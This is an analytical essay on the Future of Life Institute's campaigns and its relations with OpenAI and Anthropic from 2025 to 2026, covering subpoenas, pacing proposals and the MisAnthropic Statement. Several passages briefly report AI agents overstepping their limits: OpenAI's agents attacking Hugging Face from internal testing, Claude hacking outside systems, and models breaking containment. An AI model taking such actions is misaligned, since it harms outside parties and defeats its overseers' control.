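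Tegmark replied that people had been right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Ball has the stronger argument on enforcement, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, while nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a training run will produce a superintelligence. But Tegmark was making a narrower claim, that people have the right to ask for a rule before writing it, as most petitions do. The lack of a workable definition matters more once FLI asks a legislature to act.

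Kokotajlo also remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not allow it. This is one former employee's memory, but if it is accurate, FLI had picked a form of pressure that people inside OpenAI already worried about.

### Unions, churches and parents

In February 2026 FLI began its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, and on 4 March it helped to launch *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. In its announcement, FLI described the declaration as part of a "rising backlash to Silicon Valley overreach". The declaration's website displays the logos of 42 organisations, including FLI but no frontier developers.

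Three of the endorsers represent workers: the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions; the American Federation of Teachers; and SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, appear beside Progressive Democrats of America. The endorsers also include parents' groups such as Parents RISE!, older advocacy groups such as Public Citizen and Common Cause, and a few groups that, like FLI, work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI.

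| | Open letter, 2015 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | Research to make AI reliable and beneficial | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Principles for keeping people in charge of AI |
| Best-known supporters | AI researchers in universities and companies | Scientists, former officials, clergy, broadcasters and actors | Unions, religious groups, parents' groups and campaigners |
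| From the leading laboratories | DeepMind's three founders and senior researchers at Google and Facebook | An OpenAI employee, but not Altman, Amodei, Musk or Suleyman | No laboratory |

FLI kept some of its most important scientific supporters, with Hinton, Bengio and Russell backing both the 2015 letter and the 2025 statement. But it no longer needed signatures mainly to prove that experts took the danger seriously. Prince Harry's signature is good evidence about the second condition, public consent, because his opinion on that counts for as much as a physicist's. It isn't evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Bannon can also reach Republican voters who would never read a letter from Hinton.

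The declaration also brought FLI the support of whole organisations, whereas the executives had signed FLI's early documents only as individuals. The teachers' union, which endorsed the declaration, has members in every congressional district and professional lobbyists.

On 9 March FLI announced that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from AI. They planned a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, chiefly from companion chatbots. In September, after a bipartisan Senate briefing and a conference featuring both Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, Tegmark said, according to Cirrone, that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington.

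### What the coalition agrees on

Members of such a wide coalition may agree on little except their dislike of the AI companies. The quotations in FLI's own press release give this criticism some support. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to make AI incapable of harming people, in order to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, thought creating it would be immoral and "completely unnecessary". Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although FLI called it a prohibition in the headline.

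Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", which he said was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. The statement defines the word differently, and companies could keep selling every product he complained about without breaking the ban. Futurism complained that FLI had failed to point out how much damage ordinary chatbots and image generators were already doing.

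FLI treats the variety as a strength. Its release called the statement and poll signs of "a growing global consensus", and it said the March principles were meant to "clearly define the goals" of the pro-human movement. Tegmark's comparison with child labour also works as a reply, because people can agree on what should not happen without sharing their reasons. Some signatories took that view. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, said he would have written a different statement, and Zvi felt the same, but both signed to avoid splitting over small differences.

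People can sign the same petition for different reasons. The harder test for the coalition will come when a company or a legislature offers some of its members what they want. An actors' union could win control over digital copies of its members, and parents could win strict rules for chatbots, but neither deal would slow any training run. Florida's project with FLI is of this kind. The letter FLI signed with consumer and civil rights groups in September 2026 is a better sign that the coalition will last, because compulsory independent audits are a specific demand that the companies would find expensive.

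### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that OpenAI broke its founding promises when it turned from a nonprofit into a profit-seeking company. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used the case to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to nonprofits that had criticised the company.

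Tegmark received a subpoena from OpenAI in August, a month after FLI had praised the company for its thorough answers to the Index survey. FLI received another on 2 October, as it confirmed to Field (2025) in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The Statement on Superintelligence came out almost three weeks later, so OpenAI cannot have been responding to it.

At least seven nonprofits said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them: FLI, Encode, the Midas Project, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Encode, which had worked on SB 53, had only three full-time employees. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

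Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests the company had sent to Encode. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them in full.

| Number of requests | What OpenAI asked Encode to hand over | Limited to Musk? |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | Records of any part Musk played in founding Encode, of any gifts or loans from him, and of any part he played in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
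| 2 | Records of Encode's dealings with Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg over OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to these four |
| 1 | Records about bids to buy OpenAI, including one of February 2025 | No |
| 3 | The names of all Encode's donors, with amounts and dates; everything about OpenAI's governance and structure; everything about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No |

OpenAI thus named FLI alongside its two richest rivals. It included Meta because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his February 2025 attempt to buy OpenAI.

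Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and had not fully disclosed its funding, and he found it odd for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". In a second post, Kwon said that other groups, including the Midas Project, had also campaigned against the company's restructuring. He added that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, so critics were making too much of one word.

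Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought the lawsuit was a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". A sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner, while SB 53 was still before the legislature. Kwon replied that deputies often serve legal papers as a second job and that this one had called first. Johnston wrote on X that he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI had instead asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring.

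The nonprofits' best evidence is the breadth of the requests. Requests about Musk's gifts, his role in founding Encode and his part in the open letter would have covered most of what Kwon said he wanted to know. Encode's private messages about SB 53 would mainly have shown OpenAI whom its opponents were talking to about a law that would bind it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly received similar demands about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, and about a bill that might have stopped OpenAI's restructuring.

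OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, whose staff had told the company months earlier that they had no relationship with Musk. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, called the subpoena "a fishing expedition". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Kwon was right that American lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, but the recipient has to pay a lawyer to narrow the request. Encode found a lawyer who worked for free, which Calvin said had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal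 fees.

None of this proves that OpenAI set out to frighten anybody. A legal team facing Musk, who had already tried to buy the company, might have sent the same requests out of suspicion and poor judgement. The burden fell mostly on groups with very little money. FLI could easily afford lawyers, and Aguirre calmly told Field that the subpoenas were "quite broad" and that FLI remained focused on its mission. FLI went ahead with the statement three weeks after receiving its subpoena. The subpoenas did not deter Ekō or Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology either, as both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration the following spring.

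### What the court settled

A judge had shown some impatience with OpenAI before the nonprofits went public. The judge had allowed the company to seek evidence about Musk's plans for OpenAI and his efforts to acquire it, but in August 2025 said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. In that remark the judge criticized how much OpenAI had asked for, but did not find that it meant to intimidate anyone.

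Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied, and by October Kwon said that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of the company's questions "still haven't been answered". OpenAI seems not to have pursued the matter further. This is weak evidence against Calvin's charge, since a company determined to wear out its critics could have gone to court to force an answer. It also suggests that OpenAI did not badly need the documents.

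The trial did not help either side of this argument, and the jury was never asked to consider who funded OpenAI's critics. On 18 May 2026 the Oakland jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reported that an appeal would follow.

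OpenAI continued to pursue Musk. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI still accuses Musk and unnamed "intermediaries" of running a smear campaign on its web page *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, and says there is evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. The page does not name FLI or any of the other nonprofits, although it would have been the obvious place for OpenAI to publish any proof that Musk was paying or directing them.

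### FLI and Musk

OpenAI had a better reason to ask FLI about Musk than to ask any of the others. Musk had been FLI's main early donor, and he had signed the pause letter while setting up a rival to OpenAI. FLI could not say, as Calvin could of Encode, that it had never spoken to Musk.

By 2025, however, FLI did not need Musk's money, since Buterin's gift was worth roughly fifty times Musk's pledge. Musk would also have little to gain from secretly funding FLI. It now refuses donations from his AI company, and its reviewers gave that company a D in July 2025, a month before the first subpoenas, and an F a year later. The ban FLI asked for in October 2025 would stop Musk's company as well as Altman's, and Musk didn't sign the call for it.

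FLI's and Musk's interests still overlapped, because anything FLI did to slow the leading laboratory could help a newer one like his, whatever FLI thought of him. But wanting the same company restrained doesn't mean that one was working for the other. A lawyer would need evidence of money or instructions to show that, and none has become public.

FLI's accounts don't show where the Lightcone Foundation, its main source of income in 2025, got its money. Buterin is by far the most likely source, but FLI's rule against company donations, as worded, would not exclude a personal gift from Musk. A short subpoena asking only whether Musk had given FLI or Lightcone any money in recent years would have been reasonable, and FLI could have settled the question by publishing the answer.

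Despite the dispute, OpenAI again answered the survey for FLI's AI Safety Index in 2026. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, was one of the seven reviewers. The panel gave OpenAI a slightly higher score than in July 2025, before the subpoenas.

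## Anthropic in 2026: agreement on slowing down, and a public accusation

Anthropic seemed the frontier developer most likely to find common ground with FLI. FLI's panel ranked it first for safety, it had endorsed SB 53, and it was helping to elect candidates who favoured regulation. In June 2026 the two organisations publicly agreed that AI development might have to slow down. Five months later, just before Anthropic's share listing, FLI's chair and chief executive signed a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

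### The promise to stop alone

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the safeguards the policy required, according to Exame (2026). To keep that promise, it might have had to stop while its competitors carried on.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Under the third version of the policy, it will consider delaying development if it is ahead of its competitors and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts.

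Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, told *Time* that the change was not a U-turn. The new wording follows from that reason, because a company with a lead can stop for a while without being overtaken.

But the wording also limits how long a pause could last. A company with a three-month lead could stop for about three months before losing its lead, however dangerous its model was. FLI requested a six-month pause in 2023. If every laboratory adopted the same rule, only the leader would have to consider pausing, and each company would decide for itself whether it was the leader.

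Tegmark blamed the companies for the race they said they were trapped in. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. The criticism was less fair to Anthropic than to most of its rivals, because Anthropic had supported SB 53. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, and it did not stop Anthropic from weakening its own framework five months after Newsom signed the law.

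### The Department of War

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the American government that month. In the autumn of 2025 it had refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, to let the armed forces use Claude for "all lawful purposes", although a $200 million deal was at stake. Amodei would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, as d’Ancona (2026) recounts in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. In February the Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI took the business.

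No other AI company, not even a Chinese one, had faced an equivalent sanction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Anthropic went to court, and The National reported in November that the legal dispute was still going on. The refusal also helped Anthropic in a way Amodei could hardly have counted on, because Claude went to the top of the app rankings as people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions.

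FLI had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, so this might have brought the two sides closer. But in July Tegmark pointed to Anthropic, along with OpenAI and Google, when he told Axios how far companies had moved from their old bans on military work. "Boy oh boy has that changed," he said. He was right about the general trend, but the one weapon Anthropic refused to help with was the kind FLI had wanted governments to ban from the start, and the company took a large risk by refusing.

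### June: "ready to work with anyone who agrees"

In early June, Anthropic published a post on recursive self-improvement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), the post suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that Anthropic's peers around the world agreed to it and the agreement could be enforced.

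These conditions are close to those in FLI's 2023 letter, which Anthropic had neither supported nor opposed. Three years later, Anthropic accepted most of the letter's design, but only as something to consider, and it set no date.

FLI responded warmly. In its *Statement* (2026) of 8 June, Aguirre said that AI companies were recognising, "both publicly and privately", that a pause or slowdown in some kinds of development was crucial. He said this should give everyone hope and that FLI would "stand ready to work with anyone who agrees". But FLI also pointed out that nobody had heeded its 2023 letter. In 2024 Aguirre had written that the same companies were placing profit above people.

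Others were more suspicious. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share listing on 1 June, about a week after it closed a $65 billion funding round. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it frighteningly powerful. The post is poor evidence for either view. Few companies about to sell shares would suggest that their industry slow down, but a company gives up nothing by proposing a slowdown that depends on every rival's consent.

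Many of Anthropic's staff seem to have sincerely supported slowing down. In July, employees of the frontier developers began signing a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI and 191 for Google, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic supplied nearly half the names, although it is much smaller than Google.

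### Amodei's September essay

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic that week, wrote that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He accused the leading companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed with much of this. According to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026), he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human interests. In July, FLI's reviewers had reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's plans.

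City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company also cited its scaling policy as a guide to when it would slow down. This was less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier, because the policy now required Anthropic only to consider a delay.

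Amodei answered at greater length on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give independent evaluators permanent access to their systems, at the level an employee has.
- Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on shared safety standards.
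- Governments would cooperate internationally on the risks.

Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in, whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that companies review one another's models, but he did not promise to let evaluators into xAI.

Every earlier attempt at cooperation suffered because no laboratory could check what its competitors were doing. Evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees, could do that. But monitoring alone doesn't slow a company down, and the steps that might do so need agreement among competitors and governments. Only the last of those steps would include Chinese developers.

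FLI said little in public about the essay. Its next statements dealt with governments, but they suggest what it would have wanted from Amodei as well. On 24 September, responding to world leaders at the United Nations, FLI welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions". Four days later, Brakel called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. This went further than Amodei's essay, since none of the three steps was itself a limit on using AI to build better AI.

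### The leaked bill

That autumn the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended it in a post that Zvi reproduced with his own objections. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a law. The draft left out the ideas in Amodei's essay because the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation.

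Preemption was the most contentious part. Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on matters such as incident reporting and safety test disclosure, while leaving states free to protect children and whistleblowers and to apply ordinary liability law. Cimino said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override the states only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. FLI had asked in September for a federal floor instead, so the two sides disagreed more about preemption than about pace.

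Zvi did not think the standard was strong, and he described the draft as a version of the FRONTIER Act that was better in some places, worse in others, and weaker overall. Under Anthropic's draft, the commerce secretary would have to ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request, and could not suspend a company's work directly. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, though he agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.

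Zvi answered that a government facing a risk of irreversible disaster has to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards. He also expected the company to choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Zvi has the better argument where a model might escape control within days. Cimino had a point about slower dangers, because an administration that had already punished Anthropic over a contract dispute might also misuse a power to suspend the company's work.

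They also disagreed about how much harm should trigger the law. Anthropic had taken its threshold from California law. Zvi, who gave it as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, objected that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell far below it. But according to Cimino, the draft separately required a company to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems, which seems to describe that attack. The draft would also have let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which Zvi called a big improvement on earlier bills.

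Cimino promised to revise the language on preemption and said that Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry. Zvi thought Anthropic had asked for too little at a time when lawmakers were moving towards regulation. A bill that might have been a fair compromise in 2025 was now a poor offer. Meta had just withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections, and Democrats looked likely to win the House.

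### The "race to the top"

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, used the leak to ask what kind of company Anthropic was. He listed nine things it had done in a year, and Zvi reprinted the list with Amodei's reply. Several of the nine were about speed: $500 billion in computing deals, a team to design its own chips, and heavy spending on AI that does AI research. Others were about candour. Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not evidence of misaligned goals, and later withdrew the claim.

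Amodei thanked Calvin and said that something would be wrong if nobody criticised a company of Anthropic's size. He disagreed with the conclusion, saying that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which it shows how to build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company doing it is at the frontier. He listed decisions that had made AI safer and lost Anthropic money or goodwill.

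| Decision | What it cost or risked, by Amodei's account |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, and arguing for a stronger version | Political danger, when AI regulation was very unpopular |
| Strict filters against biological weapons | They block harmless research too, and competitors advertise looser ones |
| Keeping its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software, from general release between February and June | Probably a large part of a lead of several months |
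| Calling in June for government power to block models | Intense attacks |
| Refusing the Department of War's demands | The company's future |
| Backing limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners on whom it depends |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Significant short-term business |

This is probably a stronger record than any other frontier developer's. Zvi accepted that Anthropic had given up a lot, though he thought circumstances had left it little choice in several cases. The delay to Mythos is particularly good evidence, because Amodei says the company gave up part of its lead so that others could fix their software first.

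But none of these was a decision to delay building a more capable model. They restrict who may use the models and for what, or they support rules for the industry. FLI fears loss of control above all, and a system can escape from a laboratory even if the laboratory never sells it. Amodei treated Calvin's points about chips, computing power and Claude's share of research as ordinary business that predated the call for pacing, but FLI would say that the race consists of this ordinary business.

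Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have better handled the letter to Congress, the draft bill, and its remark after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". He defended the February policy, saying the company needed flexibility.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, when Anthropic was about to begin trading on the Nasdaq, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a paragraph of four charges and a conclusion. At least 80 people had signed it when the press reported it, and about 430 by the evening of the listing, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. The title used Musk's favourite insult for the company, though his name was not on the list.

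FLI did not sign as an organisation. The list published on the first day contained only individuals, but the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signatories as an organisation. Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, all signed and gave their FLI titles. Because FLI's chair and chief executive both signed, the public will reasonably take the view to be FLI's.

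The other three members of FLI's board were not on that list. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, would have been condemning a company he helped start. Krakovna has spent her career at one of Anthropic's competitors. FLI may have kept its name off the statement because its directors disagreed, but it may equally have left the choice to individuals because the statement was meant for individuals to sign.

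David Krueger, who has graded Anthropic in every edition of FLI's Index, signed too. His signature is consistent with his grading, because a company can be the safest of nine and still be unsafe, and a C+ does not mean a company is safe. Anthropic could still ask whether he should grade it again.

The signatories first accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The evidence for this is good. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to Mint. Tegmark said that Anthropic's leaders were "pedal to the metal" in private and boasted of a "competitive advantage" to prospective investors. By November they were making much the same case in a public filing, so the charge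 of secrecy is the weakest part of his complaint.

Amodei answered that Anthropic holds back some of the speed that AI gives it. On the day of the listing, he compared this to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and chooses 90 while working out how to drive safely. Times Leader's *Anthropic's IPO launch filled with contradictions* reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, but even in Amodei's comparison Anthropic is speeding up, since 90 is one and a half times 60.

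The charge that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and customers is true in that its reputation helps it attract them, but the charge is damaging only if that reputation is false. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it", and FLI's panel has put Anthropic ahead of its rivals four times.

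Some campaigners think Anthropic's sincerity makes matters worse. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI and signed the statement, calls Anthropic "the most insidious AI company" in *Anthropic delenda est*. She thinks it has persuaded people that someone can build superintelligence safely, when nobody knows whether that is possible. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk, argued similarly that if a company this worried is building AI, everyone else feels entitled to. If they are right, a careful Anthropic does more to legitimise the race than a reckless one would. This is hard to test, because OpenAI and Google would have had ample commercial reason to continue without Anthropic's example.

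According to the signatories, Anthropic has also "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It certainly weakened them, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, because Anthropic published the new policy and Kaplan discussed it with *Time*. The word better describes another item on Calvin's list, Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework". Anthropic was the first company to write one, and Calvin called it weaker than the main policy because nothing in it binds the company's internal use of its models. This is a serious omission, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had never left OpenAI's internal testing.

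The claim that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" is the hardest to assess. The Center for AI Safety says the company resisted SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and a bill called the AEGIS Act, and argued privately for federal law to override state law. The leaked draft supports the claim about federal law. The record on SB 1047 is mixed, since Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill. The Center says Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans. That explanation fits SB 53 fairly well, but Amodei has also called for the government to have the power to block models, which could hurt Anthropic as much as any other company.

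Several signatories meant something different by "self-serving". Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist whom Tegmark once cited as an example of people who would welcome being replaced, fears that Anthropic will use safety rules to shut out competitors, according to Dellinger's (2026) *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*. Supporters of open models share this worry. In July Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter supporting them, and The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* complained that compulsory testing could restrict open models. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models and regarded those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

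FLI wants compulsory testing for every frontier developer, so Tegmark signed a statement that some of the other signatories would use against his proposals. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, admitted that the coalition disagreed about almost everything else.

The statement ends with a call to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The listing raised $81.3 billion, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. According to Dossier, a hostile source that thinks FLI wants too much power as well, Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes through a special corporate vehicle. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect most of the board. These arrangements make it harder for shareholders to force Anthropic to hurry, but they also leave a very small group in charge of a technology that Anthropic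 calls dangerous.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the price when trading opened, d'Ancona put the total promised by founders, staff and the company at $390 billion. The pledges answer a charge of greed, but the signatories were complaining about control over the models, which giving away money does not change.

### Those who did not sign

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who promotes open models, agreed that Anthropic was "power seeking" and that it did not acknowledge the risks it creates. But he called the statement "too strong for my taste" and did not sign it.

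Hendrycks said that many AI safety groups had told him privately that they agreed but could not sign without risking relationships or future funding. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". He named no groups, so nobody can check this, and some may have said they agreed as a polite way to refuse. The promised donations still make his account believable, because a small research charity would hesitate to offend people who are about to give away hundreds of billions of dollars.

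FLI takes no money from Anthropic, so its leaders had no financial reason to moderate what they said and risked little by signing except good relations with the company.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell were also missing from the first list, although all three had signed FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence a year earlier. They may have disagreed with the statement or may not have seen it in time. Before it came out, Zvi wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", a judgement that a cautious critic could accept more easily than the statement. The signatories left out the first half of that judgement, for which FLI's own Index provides evidence.

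### Slower, or not at all

Tegmark urged people to think twice before buying the shares and risking "the lives of their loved ones". The shares still opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement.

At the opening bell, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". As worded, the promise did not depend on what competitors did or on whether Anthropic was ahead. It went further than the February policy and was close to what FLI had asked for in 2023. But a chief executive's remark at a stock exchange is easier to abandon than a written policy, and Anthropic had abandoned a written policy nine months before. By late November, there was no sign that it had added the new promise to its policy.

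FLI and Anthropic also mean different things by slowing down. If AI would reach superintelligence in two years at Amodei's 200 miles an hour, it would take about four and a half years at 90. The extra two and a half years would be very valuable if researchers could use them to learn to control such a system, as Anthropic hopes. If they could not, Anthropic would have to stop, but its strategy depends on staying at the frontier. FLI's 2025 statement would forbid superintelligence until both its conditions were met, however long that took.

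A law could close part of this gap, because Anthropic could stop without falling behind if everyone else had to stop too. Both sides say they want one, but FLI had reason to think it could get a better law than Anthropic's draft without Anthropic's help. On 5 November, after the midterm elections, FLI published a statement by Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, titled "The pro-human movement is winning". Two weeks later, his colleagues signed the statement against Anthropic.
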